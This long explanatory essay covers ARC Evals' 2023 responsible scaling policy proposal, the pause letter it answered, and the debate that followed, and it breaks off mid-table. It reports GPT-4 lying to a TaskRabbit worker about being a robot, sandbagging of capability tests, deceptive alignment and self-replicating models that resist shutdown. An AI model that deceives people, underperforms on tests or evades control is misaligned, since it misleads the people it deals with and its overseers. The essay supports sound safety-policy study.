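# ARC Evals' 2023 responsible scaling proposal: a conditional pause between halting and racing

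## ARC Evals and the choice between pausing and continuing in 2023

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is an AI developer's published statement of which model abilities it can handle safely with its present safeguards, and when it would stop making its models more capable until those safeguards improve. ARC Evals, a small American group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed in September 2023 that developers adopt such policies. The group renamed itself METR that December. Its proposal came six months into a public argument over whether developers should pause building stronger models or continue, and people have disagreed since about whether an RSP amounts to pausing or continuing.

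### The March 2023 letter and its critics

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Eight days earlier OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4, its strongest language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer whatever a user types). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable halt that included all the leading developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a halt quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write common safety protocols, checked by independent auditors, so that any system following the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable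 doubt".

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) set out the limits of the demand nine days later. The Institute expected the pause to affect only the handful of companies able to train such models, and it was not asking anyone to withdraw a product or give up AI research in general. It answered the objection that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means by saying that most researchers treat the total computation used in training as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. It also guessed that the companies themselves would like a pause but kept going because of competitive pressure. It conceded that the laws and regulators it was asking for would take longer than six months to put in place.

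The letter spread quickly. Kahn (2023) reported on it for Fortune on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and the Institute has since counted more than 31,000 signatures.

Some of the best-known people in the field thought a pause was a mistake. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, held an online discussion in April called "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea", which drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat. LeCun objected to slowing the growth of knowledge at all. Ng thought that the scenarios people feared, such as humanity losing control of an AI system, were unlikely and distracted from the good that existing systems were doing. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, took a position in between. Fortune (2023) reported that he agreed that AI needed regulation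 but not a moratorium.

People who opposed the halt thought development should go on and society should deal with the risks as they appeared. ARC Evals later described this view sympathetically in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. In this account, it is too early to worry about abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and developers have to keep building more advanced systems to learn what the threats are.

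### ARC Evals and its tests

ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in April 2021 to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Beth Barnes joined from OpenAI in 2022 to start its evaluations team, ARC Evals. On its early home page, ARC Evals described itself as a small team led by Barnes, largely separate from ARC's other work and advised by Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Its partners were OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

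ARC Evals wrote that it aimed to assess risks accurately and did not advocate either faster or slower AI progress. But it held that a company should not decide alone whether to build or release a model that poses a significant risk of global catastrophe. It was also exploring the idea of safety standards that companies might adopt voluntarily and earn certification for.

The team tested for autonomous replication, which means that a model can keep itself running on a cloud server, get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. Copying a model means copying its weights, the long list of numbers that training produces and that determines how the model responds. Someone who stole GPT-4's weights, for example, could run the model on their own machines without OpenAI's usage restrictions.

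OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4 and described the tests in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The testers connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then tested whether this system, running on a cloud service with a little money and an account for querying a language model, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust. They found it ineffective at these tasks. In one well-known episode, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block bots) and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

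OpenAI published the limits of the finding alongside it. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen material) and never had the version that OpenAI released, which could work with longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the released version and do its own fine-tuning. The tests of March 2023 therefore showed that some early versions of GPT-4, with modest help, failed at a hard task, but they did not clear the released version.

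The team also tested Claude before its wider release, as *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) noted in May. The paper supplied much of the vocabulary for what followed. It defines a dangerous-capability evaluation as a test of whether a model could do a harmful task if it or its user tried, and an alignment evaluation as a test of whether the model is inclined to do harm. For example, telling a model to steal a student's password with a fake email, and stepping in whenever it refuses, is a dangerous-capability evaluation.

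ARC Evals tested whether language-model agents could replicate on their own. For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave each one twelve tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a file system to phishing for the Harvard login of a real student, who had agreed to take part. In the phishing run, the testers overrode ten refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions, because they were measuring ability. The agent then researched a different person with the same name and used the wrong person's details in the email. Across the 48 runs, the agents completed only the easiest tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues judged them far from able to replicate on their own.

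ARC Evals was much less sure about what would come next. It wrote that better fine-tuning or better software around the same models could produce more capable agents, so its results did not set an upper limit on the risk from a given model. The results also did not give good assurance about a next generation trained with, for example, a hundred times the effective computation, unless someone tested that generation during training.

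This barely changed the March argument, since the letter concerned models stronger than GPT-4 and nobody had those to test. But the testers now had a method, so people could consider letting test results decide when to stop. Four months before any RSP appeared, Shevlane and colleagues had already recommended the basic idea, that a developer should delay a planned training run or pause one under way if results were sufficiently worrying. Shevlane's co-authors included Christiano and staff of three of the leading companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute had consulted another co-author, Yoshua Bengio, on the pause letter.

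### Two kinds of pause

The Future of Life Institute wanted to limit training runs. ARC Evals had a broader target, scaling, which it defined as any increase in what AI systems can do beyond what people have seen before, whether from a larger training run or from better tools, prompting and fine-tuning. If a company connects last year's model to a web browser and the model can then run errands it could not run before, the company is scaling, even though it has not trained a new model.

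An unconditional pause begins immediately, regardless of test results. Under the March letter's proposal, for example, every lab would have stopped training stronger systems for six months, even if no one had found a dangerous one. A conditional pause begins only when a model's abilities cross a set limit without adequate safeguards, and it ends when the safeguards are in place. For example, if a developer found that its newest model could guide a terrorist through making a bioweapon, and that the developer's security was too weak to prevent theft of the weights, it would build no more models with that ability until its security was good enough.

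Under the letter's proposal, the leading developers stop first and resume when they have protocols they can trust, whereas under a conditional pause they continue until a test gives a reason to stop. A conditional pause therefore depends on somebody running the right test in time and the developer acting on the result. ARC Evals hoped the arrangement would attract both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry.

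### September to November 2023

The six-month pause the Institute asked for would have ended on 22 September. By then, no government had imposed a moratorium and the leading companies had not announced a joint halt.

On 19 September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to pause the training of more powerful models if its scaling outpaced its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. ARC Evals announced the same day that it would leave ARC and become a separate organisation, according to the list in METR's *Updates*. It published its post on RSPs in general on 26 September.

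Although Anthropic published first, both organisations' accounts suggest that ARC Evals did not derive its proposal from Anthropic's document. ARC Evals said at the start of its post that it had been consulting with several parties on such policies. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its help, particularly with tests of autonomous abilities, and credited it with originating the framework that inspired the company's approach. Neither account makes clear how much Anthropic's drafting shaped that framework in return. Because Anthropic published first, for a week the public had a developer's version of the idea but no independent description of a good RSP to compare it with.

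Politicians had also used the phrase. ARC Evals pointed readers to a press release from a California state senator and to a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British secretary of state for science, innovation and technology.

In October the argument moved largely to LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers use. The forum's index *Responsible Scaling Policies* lists the posts by date. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, posted "RSPs are pauses done right" on 14 October. Christiano gave his views on RSPs and regulation on 24 October. On 25 October Siméon Campos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, responded to Hubinger's title with "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". Karnofsky's essay on pausing and RSPs followed on 27 October.

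On 26 October, ARC Evals edited its post. Some readers had worried that people would think the group considered RSPs a good substitute for regulation, or a conditional pause a good substitute for an immediate one that could be achieved globally and reliably. In the revised paragraph, ARC Evals says it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient and does not intend to replace regulation. It added in a footnote that views on pauses varied within the group. The footnote does not state how many readers raised the concern, but it shows that within a month of publication ARC Evals thought the misreading likely enough to address.

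The British government had meanwhile taken up the idea under a different name, which Anthropic welcomed in its *Responsible Capability Scaling*. On 1 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke about the company's policy at the AI Safety Summit, which the government hosted at Bletchley Park. On 4 December ARC Evals completed its separation from ARC and became METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

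When Amodei spoke, six weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the company had not yet had to do anything painful. It judged that its current models were below the level that would trigger its stricter safeguards, and it had assured customers that the policy would not disrupt its products. The evidence on the dispute between Hubinger and Campos therefore comes mostly from later years. It bears on two questions, and the answer to both could be yes. The first is whether RSPs worked as a pause, meaning that developers stopped, or stood ready to stop, when their models became too capable for their safeguards. The second is whether RSPs made continued scaling easier to defend than it would otherwise have been.

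## What the September 2023 proposal asked of AI developers

ARC Evals wanted each developer to write down in advance which abilities would make its models too dangerous to keep improving. In a post on 26 September 2023, it outlined such a document, gave two worked examples, and explained why it wanted companies to adopt one. It credited Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and a colleague, Chris Painter, for help with framing and language. METR now hosts a version that ARC Evals revised a month later, and part of the dispute over the proposal concerns lines it changed in that revision.

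### The five components

ARC Evals proposed that companies writing an RSP should answer a question about each of five topics: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. A separate guide offered sample language for companies building the most capable models and simpler advice for everyone else.

The limits are the specific observations that would show that further scaling is unsafe, or that it might well be. A usable limit would be something like a model being able to talk a beginner through growing a certain pathogen without serious mistakes. A promise to stop if the company's models become too dangerous would not qualify, because nobody could tell whether the company had kept it. A developer that waits for proof of danger has set its limit later than ARC Evals wanted.

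Protections are the existing safeguards the developer relies on to prevent a catastrophe. Limits depend on them, since a limit marks the point where those safeguards would no longer be enough. Two companies with identical models could reasonably set different limits if one guards its weights well and the other lets many employees copy them. A company can also raise its limits by improving its safeguards, and ARC Evals was counting on that incentive. It wrote that a developer with an RSP commits to succeeding at safeguards if it wants to keep scaling past a dangerous point.

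The evaluation component asks for procedures that promptly catch early warning signs that a model is approaching a limit. The warning has to come early because improving security may take longer than building the next model. Testers also have to get the best performance they can from the model. In a comment on Christiano's October essay, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, someone who helped draft the test method in Anthropic's policy said that testers count a task as passed if the model succeeds one time in ten, spend about $1,000 on computing per task, and first tune the model on similar tasks. The commenter invited critics to argue that testing after every fourfold increase in effective computation (computing power adjusted for better training methods) was too infrequent.

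The response is what the developer does once a model has crossed a limit. ARC Evals asked that a developer that cannot improve its safeguards quickly be prepared to pause further improvements in ability until the safeguards are good enough, and to treat any dangerous model it already has with sufficient caution. The pause is not automatic, so a company that could fix its security in a few weeks might never pause. The post gives no figure for "quickly".

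In the parts of the proposal described so far, the developer writes the limits, runs the tests, judges its own safeguards and decides whether to stop. On accountability, ARC Evals asked how the company would ensure it kept its commitments, how others could verify this or at least notice a failure, and how outsiders could criticise the policy. It also asked how the company would avoid rushed or opaque changes to the policy, since a company close to a limit could escape a pause by rewriting the limit. Anthropic's first policy required publication and board approval for changes. Christiano thought this much better than nothing, but would have preferred effective independent oversight.

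In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a written dialogue from 29 October 2023, one of the two participants found the basic definition confused and objected to the idea that an RSP "specifies" what a developer can handle safely. The critic argued that this is a matter of fact, and that a policy can only record what the developer believes about it. The other participant agreed that the definition would be better with the word "claim" in it, and thought an RSP was valuable because it gives outsiders a claim to attack. The critic also thought that a forecast of a company's decisions and a promise that binds the company are different documents, and that companies will promise little if they cannot take a promise back. The critic preferred the name "Conditional Pause Commitments", under which a company would state only when it would stop and when it would resume. The other participant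 also liked that name better, but pointed out that it leaves out the safeguards that the stopping point depends on.

### A model that could help build a bioweapon

ARC Evals' first example is bioterrorism. In 2023, someone who knew enough biology could probably build a dangerous bioweapon and might cause a pandemic, but few people knew enough. A future language model could change this by walking a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail. ARC Evals cited biologists who had argued that such models might remove some of the barriers that earlier weapons programmes faced.

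The developer commits to testing its models for the ability to help develop bioweapons. ARC Evals didn't specify a test or a score, but it did say what should follow if a model shows strong ability. First, the developer must make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get the model to help with a bioweapon. It might restrict and monitor use or train the model to refuse, but its measures must work with very high reliability. Second, its security must be strong enough for it to be confident that no malicious actor could steal the weights or get around the restrictions some other way. Without that security, the restrictions would do little, because a thief could retrain a stolen copy to stop refusing.

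Under the proposal, a developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and stop developing further models with this ability until its security is good enough.

Only the security failure stops scaling in this example. If a company had excellent security but users kept finding ways around its restrictions on biology questions, ARC Evals' wording would let it go on training stronger models as long as it let nobody use them. The people who signed the March letter wanted training itself to stop, but here that depends on how well a company can protect its model weights.

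ARC Evals wrote that strong security must be in place before it is safe to build the model. That order is also awkward, because a developer finds out what a model can do by testing it, and by then the model exists, at least in part. A company that discovers the ability and the security gap at the same time already holds weights worth stealing, so the example has it protect them as best it can and hold off on the next model. To have strong security in place before building the model, the company would have to predict the ability from an earlier, weaker one.

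The example also sets two different standards of security. It first requires the developer to be confident that no malicious actors could steal the weights, which would include the intelligence services of hostile states. A few lines later, it sets a much easier standard, allowing a developer to continue deploying if it can prevent harmful use and theft by terrorists. A company writing its own policy could quote either. ARC Evals called the examples illustrative best guesses, though, and said it had phrased them without caveats for simplicity.

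ARC Evals wanted developers to have a realistic way to resume deployment because it expected models to gain the ability to help with bioweapons along with very beneficial abilities, such as helping with medical research. A rule that banned every model with the dangerous ability would ban those benefits too.

### A model that can copy itself

The second example involves an ability that ARC Evals was already testing for, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), where adaptation means coping with new obstacles. Criminals or a hostile state could use a system with this ability as an unusually flexible computer worm that spreads by deceiving people as well as by exploiting software flaws. It could grow to millions of copies and carry out cybercrime or misinformation campaigns on a scale that nobody can manage today. ARC Evals thought there was a chance that such systems would be impractical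 to shut down if even a few people supported them.

The developer would test regularly for ARA and take "decisive action" if the ability appeared before the developer could contain it. Containment again means very good security for the weights, but here the model itself might try to steal them. Decisive action could mean confining the system to extremely secure settings, pausing further development to work on the risks, or both. So a company could respond to ARA without pausing, provided that the setting was in fact secure.

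ARC Evals also said the requirement could be relaxed if society became able to handle self-replicating models, perhaps because highly capable AI systems were in wide use and kept each other in check. That would require high confidence that those systems were aligned. Whether a developer's safeguards were adequate would then depend partly on what others had built.

Neither example includes a number. In March 2024 METR, as the group was now called, published an example protocol for testing autonomy that shows how much work a real limit would take. The protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and each level takes four times as long as the one below, so level 6 tasks take 64 to 256 hours. One level 6 task is to find a weakness in a network, write a worm that exploits it and turn the network's computers into a botnet, a group of machines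 under the attacker's control. Testers add up the model's average success rates at each level to get a total, L, and convert it into a time horizon in hours, H = 4^L / 60.

One of METR's examples is a model that completes 100% of level 0 tasks, 94% of level 1, 80% of level 2, 50% of level 3, 10% of level 4 and none above that. As fractions, these add up to 3.34. Raising 4 to the power 3.34 gives a horizon of about 102 minutes, or 1.7 hours. Roughly speaking, the model's failures on tasks shorter than this balance its successes on longer ones.

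The developer would then raise the score to account for any gain it expected from more training or better tools, and compare it with thresholds for four actions: holding the weights, using the model internally, releasing it, and building an improved version. Setting the thresholds requires deciding how much risk is acceptable and estimating how likely a model with a given score is to cause a catastrophe. METR's example of acceptable risk was a chance of catastrophe below 1% over a company's existence, which may mean keeping the risk from the next few increases in scale under 0.1%. METR wrote that it did not yet have a method it could defend for matching scores to safeguards.

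METR offered a very cautious lower bound of one hour. If a model scored below that, none of the four actions seemed likely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even if the improved version used four times the effective computation. The example model, at 1.7 hours, is already above the bound. For a model that crossed a threshold, METR suggested that the right response would often be to pause and develop better tests before spending heavily on safeguards against a danger that might not exist. It also recognized that a company that may write new tests after failing the old ones will be under pressure to write tests it can pass, so it proposed scrutiny by independent experts and, where possible, the public.

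### The indefinite pause

ARC Evals thought that some AI abilities would need safeguards far beyond any available in 2023. Its examples were the ability to bring about human extinction and the ability to automate AI research, which could quickly lead to the first. Adequate safeguards might require major advances in the basic science of AI safety and information security, and nobody could predict how long those would take. In such a case, an RSP "might commit to an indefinite pause" until the safeguards were adequate.

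This is the closest the proposal comes to the moratorium that some of its readers wanted, but it is still a conditional pause. It is also optional, since ARC Evals wrote that an RSP might include it and did not make it one of the five components.

### What ARC Evals hoped RSPs would do

ARC Evals reasoned that people who disagreed about the danger could accept the same policy. Someone who thinks dangerous abilities are close expects the tests to find them soon and development to stop, while someone who thinks the worry is premature expects the tests to find nothing and development to continue. They can disagree about the future as long as they agree on the tests. In the revised text, ARC Evals added the condition, in brackets, that the evaluations had to be "sufficiently accurate".

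An RSP was also meant to make a developer set priorities, which a general promise to be careful about security, misuse and alignment does not require. The developer has to name the AI abilities it cannot handle and work out what it would need to handle them, so it knows which tests to run first and which safeguards to start building now.

ARC Evals' longer-term aim was what it called evals-based rules, which would require developers to test their systems for dangerous abilities and would restrict a system when nothing else could contain the risk. It thought voluntary policies could give the world experience with such rules. It expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong first RSP within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticize the policies, while the companies learned by running tests and solving practical problems. Eventually more than one company would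 have a policy that had worked in practice, and governments could draw on the methods and hire people who had worked on them. ARC Evals did not expect regulators to copy the policies, and thought outsiders would probably want higher standards than companies had set for themselves. It imagined industry standards, outside audits and national laws, and eventually international enforcement through treaties, conditional sanctions or diplomatic pressure.

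### When a developer could continue anyway

ARC Evals recognised that RSPs might fail to reduce the risk, or even increase it, if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones moved as fast as they could. It therefore proposed that a developer could write some flexibility into its policy through an escape clause with conditions.

The developer may continue scaling "in some scenarios", which ARC Evals did not describe, but only if it believes that the risk from other actors' continued scaling is unacceptably high and has exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. While scaling, it must keep working with governments or other authorities on immediate measures to limit scaling by all developers, including itself.

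A developer that invokes the clause must also explicitly tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is doing so, that its scaling is no longer safe, and that AI systems, including its own, pose a catastrophic risk now and not in a hypothetical future. It must be accountable for the decision to continue scaling.

Few chief executives would want to tell a government that their own product might cause a catastrophe. The clause relies mainly on this reluctance, which would give a company a strong reason to improve its safeguards in time to avoid using it. A company cannot use it merely because it is falling behind commercially. However, the company itself judges whether its rivals are too dangerous and whether it has tried everything else, and it does not have to tell the public. ARC Evals also did not exclude from the clause the extreme abilities that might call for an indefinite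 pause, so a company could adopt both provisions and later use the clause to avoid the pause.

A developer using the clause would still have to test rigorously for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals thought that even a policy with this flexibility would be a first step towards stricter rules.

### The weaknesses it admitted

The science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and ARC Evals was not sure that anyone could build tests that reliably caught early warning signs without constant false alarms. It is hard to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. If a developer counts a task as passed after one success in ten, it will catch more dangerous models, but it will also stop for some harmless ones, and each needless stop makes the next one harder to defend inside the company. Requiring a higher success rate leads to fewer needless stops but misses more dangerous models.

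ARC Evals also worried about "lack of fidelity in communication" over what an RSP has to do to prevent risk adequately. Some readers thought its own communication had this problem. In the discussion under *RSPs are pauses done right*, one commenter agreed that writing a good RSP was a hard open problem and did not blame ARC Evals for leaving it unsolved, but was disappointed by its communication. The commenter wanted ARC Evals to say that the field was immature, that voluntary commitments were clearly insufficient, and that it would strongly prefer governments to step in and buy time. The commenter also felt that the posts by ARC Evals, Anthropic and Hubinger all encouraged readers to ignore people asking for a moratorium and to trust industry to find a compromise. Hubinger said in the thread that he was glad people were making stronger demands.

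### The edit of 26 October 2023

ARC Evals changed more in its post than the paragraph on regulation.

| Subject | Original, 26 September | Revised, 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of RSPs | One of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of major AI catastrophes | Wide adoption of high-quality RSPs would significantly reduce the risk compared with "business as usual" |
| Regulation | RSPs as a testbed for later rules; no statement that they cannot replace regulation | Also a first step for companies, insufficient alone and no substitute for regulation, now or later |
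| People who want a moratorium and people who think it too early to worry | "A pragmatic middle ground" | "Broad appeal" to both |
| Meaning of adoption | A strong and reliable signal that the developer will in fact spot the danger and react | Ideally, a strong and reliable signal of how likely the developer is to do so |

ARC Evals also deleted a sentence about helping companies write RSPs that "aren't unduly burdensome" and don't prevent development when it is safe. In September, it had described RSPs as showing developers which safeguards to prioritise to "safely continue" development, and in October it removed the word "safely". Most of these changes withdraw a reassurance, which fits the reader complaints that prompted the edit.

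The most quoted of the deleted phrases is "pragmatic middle ground". Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe attacked it in an essay accusing AI safety researchers of hiding their real views. They wrote that ARC had described itself as a pragmatic middle ground between a moratorium and doing nothing. The essay came before the edit, when the phrase still headed a paragraph. But ARC Evals had applied the phrase to the policies, not itself, and called them only a "potential" middle ground in the sentence below. That sentence also described the people at the other end as thinking it was too early to worry about catastrophic abilities, which does not necessarily mean they wanted to do nothing. The critics' main complaint still holds, because calling a proposal the middle ground makes a moratorium look extreme. ARC Evals did not use the phrase in its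 revised summary.

The edit's statement on regulation is in the second paragraph of the main text. The immediate pause appears only in the footnote, which links to comments by Christiano and Barnes. ARC Evals took no position as a group on whether an immediate global pause would be better if the world could achieve one.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano wrote that a lasting, enforced global pause, including a halt to making some kinds of computing hardware, would reduce risk significantly more than responsible scaling policies (RSPs) would. He thought such a pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, and he did not want it to be the only option. He also wrote that he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder.

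A commenter replied that everyone with influence over policy should know that a pause is the ideal and that the only arguments against it are about feasibility. The commenter wanted ARC Evals to say so in its own post if it agreed. After the edit, the post's third footnote linked to Christiano's opinion.

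## The argument for a conditional pause and the premises it needs

Evan Hubinger made a stronger claim for RSPs than Christiano did. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, he argued that an RSP already was a pause, and a better-specified one than the one campaigners wanted. He said at the top of the essay that he had helped draft Anthropic's policy, but readers can check the argument without relying on him.

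### Writing the end of the pause into the policy

A pause, unlike a stop, is supposed to end. Hubinger reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must therefore have some idea of what would end it. Perhaps they want companies to be able to protect their model weights from foreign spies, or to show that a model isn't deceiving them. He argued that they should campaign for companies and governments to write that condition into RSPs.

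Some people have no such condition, because they want AI development to stop for good. Hubinger sympathised with them but thought a stop wasn't yet realistic. He thought the best way to get one would still be through RSPs with thresholds that are "essentially impossible to meet".

The argument works better for the end of a pause than for its beginning. The signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted training to stop at once. A typical RSP could include their condition for resuming, but the developer would keep training until a model crossed a limit. An RSP with a limit that existing models had already crossed would give them both the condition and the immediate stop. Hubinger's logic allows this, but it would be an unconditional pause in the format of an RSP, and companies would have the same reasons to refuse it as any other unconditional pause.

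Hubinger had several reasons for thinking companies would accept a later start. Companies and governments are much more willing to give up possible future value than value they already have. An RSP applies only to models with abilities that could cause specific harms, so its supporters can point to those harms. Like ARC Evals, he expected that people who doubted the danger could sign it too. He also thought early successes bring more influence, and compared this with research on American presidents, whose victories in Congress tend to lead to further victories.

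He then described a path from company policies to a regime strict enough for the most dangerous models. He offered it as one way things could go well, not as a prediction.

1. Companies commit to stop scaling when their models reach certain abilities, and to resume only when they meet certain targets for safety, alignment or security.
2. Governments see these policies in place and use them as the basis for binding regulation.
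3. Researchers learn to test models by understanding how they work internally. The tests are good enough to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals.
4. Governments require any model that might be able to take over from humans to pass these tests before its developer can scale further.
5. Companies that reach such models either pass the tests or stay blocked, which gives them a reason to move people and money from scaling into the research they need.

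Early on, the proposal relies almost entirely on dangerous-capability evaluations, because nobody has to prove that a model wouldn't try to take over if it couldn't succeed. Hubinger thought testers could establish what a model is able to do, provided they fine-tuned it and engineered the tests carefully. Nobody knew how to establish reliably what a model would choose to do. For that he looked to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a model's internal numbers what computations it is performing.

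The plan can still work if interpretability research is late, because companies would wait for it. But the pause has to stay in force for as long as the research takes, even though companies by then will have very valuable models to build.

### Four things that have to be true

For an RSP to work as a pause, tests must catch the danger in time, someone must have defined adequate safeguards beforehand, and the developer must stop if it lacks them. Its rivals must also stop, voluntarily or because the law requires it.

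Hubinger did not much mind which dangerous abilities developers test for. He expected most of them to improve together, so that a test for any one would give warning of the rest, and he suggested that developers check this. If they don't improve together, a developer could track its models' biology scores and miss the point at which the models become expert hackers. He also wanted evidence that developers would not sandbag their tests by running them in a way that makes a model look weaker than it is, and he suggested an external auditor.

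Even an honest test can miss what a model will do with better software around it, as ARC Evals had warned about its own results. Hubinger had written that careful developers could run these tests "reliably and robustly", but conceded in the discussion that this was probably too strong. He still thought the problem manageable. Better prompting and tools had so far added less than scaling, he said, and testers could check directly for the skills that would make tools more useful, such as a model's ability to correct its own mistakes. A company could also keep its largest model mostly in-house, or share it only with partners whose tools it had tested. These measures help more against misuse by customers than against theft of the weights.

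The next premise is that developers can define the necessary safeguards in advance, so that they don't have to decide what counts as adequate after they have trained a model. In the discussion of *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked which safeguards were supposed to deal with models that deceive their developers. He thought such deception was the main source of risk and that researchers could hardly even identify the problem. He feared that developers would train their models to seem less dangerous, keep scaling, and discover the danger only when a takeover had become easy. He wanted a clear threshold that nobody could game and that would bring AI development almost entirely to a halt.

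Hubinger agreed that the safeguards for such models were unknown, and he wanted RSPs to leave an explicit gap for them. A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* described Anthropic's policy as "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions", and thought this was probably acceptable. A commenter under *RSPs are pauses done right* was more worried, arguing that people under pressure for results find it easier to fill a gap with something that looks like understanding than to admit they have none.

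The gap also weakens Hubinger's complaint that pause campaigners were vague. The March letter called for protocols that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, without explaining how anyone would show this. For models capable of takeover, an RSP with an explicit gap doesn't explain it either, though it has the advantage that readers can see what is missing.

The argument also needs the developer to stop when a model crosses the limit. Hubinger's point about present and future value explains why a company would sign an RSP, but it is also a reason to doubt that the company will keep it. When the company signs, a pause would cost it only possible future revenue. When a model crosses the limit, the same pause costs it revenue from a product it could sell that month. A law would help, because a company can't change a law as easily as its own policy. Without a law, an RSP might still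 help by making a pause more likely. Christiano claimed no more than this for early policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought they create urgency around the most important safeguards and raise the chance of a pause if the safeguards come too late.

Hubinger answered the concern about rivals by arguing that voluntary commitments make regulation easier. If 80% of companies have committed to safety standards and the other 20% are continuing without them, a government can see both the problem and the obvious solution. That seems plausible, but it depends on reaching something like 80% first, and a company that expects few others to sign has a reason to wait.

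### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 20% of the next generation of models would be dangerous without better safeguards. Tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones, and the developer stops in 90% of the cases caught, resuming only when the model is safe. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous. Tests catch 160 of these and the developer stops for 144, so 56 dangerous models go ahead without better safeguards. The policy reduces the chance of this happening with any given model from 20% to 5.6%.

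If tests catch only 50% of the dangerous models and the developer stops for only 30% of those caught, the chance falls only to 17%. Tests catch 100 of the 200 dangerous models, the developer stops for 30, and the other 170 go ahead.

The general formula for the risk is D × (1 − C × S), where D is the share of models that are dangerous, C is the share of those that tests catch, and S is how often the developer stops when tests catch one. Because C and S multiply, a high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other. In the pessimistic case, perfect tests would lower the risk only from 17% to 14%, because the developer would still ignore most of the warnings.

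Christiano guessed in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might reduce risk by a factor of ten. In the example, a tenfold reduction requires C times S to be 90%, or about 95% for each. One reader called his claim wild, because much of the difference between good and bad outcomes may come from how hard the underlying problems are, which a policy can't change. Christiano's main concern was whether developers would adopt good RSPs and carry them out, which in the example is mostly a concern about S.

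This calculation assumes that safeguards always work once the developer judges them adequate. If they fail half the time, 72 of the 144 models that the developer stopped for are still dangerous when it resumes. Adding the 56 it never stopped for gives 128 dangerous models, or 12.8%.

It also leaves out rivals. Suppose three companies are building similar models, and either all three models are dangerous or none is. If only one company has an RSP, the chance that somebody builds an unprotected dangerous model stays at 20%, however careful that company is. If all three have RSPs with the better numbers, and each tests and decides independently, the chance that all three catch the danger and stop is 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72, or about 37%, so the risk falls only to about 12.5%.

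The last omission is the harm done by pausing. An unconditional pause would hold back all 1,000 models, including the 800 harmless ones, whereas the better RSP holds back 144. If everyone obeyed the unconditional pause and it lasted until the models were safe, it would prevent 56 more disasters but require 856 more pauses. That would be worthwhile if one disaster were more than about 15 times as bad as one pause, or about 6 times when the comparison is with the weaker RSP. Someone who thinks the disaster would be human extinction will believe it far exceeds either figure, and will want the unconditional pause even if the tests are good. Someone who expects a serious but recoverable accident, or who thinks rivals would ignore the pause, may not. So better tests would not settle the whole disagreement between Hubinger and the people who wanted to stop immediately.

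### Campos and the missing risk level

Even if 5.6% were a real estimate, a developer would still have to decide whether it was acceptable, and ARC Evals' five components did not require this decision. This was the centre of Siméon Campos's objection in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, posted as simeon_c (2023). He argued that other dangerous industries first state how much risk they will accept, then work to get below that level. He had spent several months studying their safety standards, particularly in nuclear power.

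In his account, risk management has six steps. An organisation sets the level of risk it will tolerate, lists everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each item is, and makes changes until the risks are below that level. It then monitors the risks and reports the results, especially to the people who bear them. American regulators, for example, require that a reactor design have a theoretical core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years. Utilities ask for once in 100,000 years, and the best plants in operation achieve about once in a million years.

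Campos compared ARC Evals' components with ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard from the International Organization for Standardization.

| ARC Evals' component | Counterpart in ISO 31000 | What Campos thought was missing |
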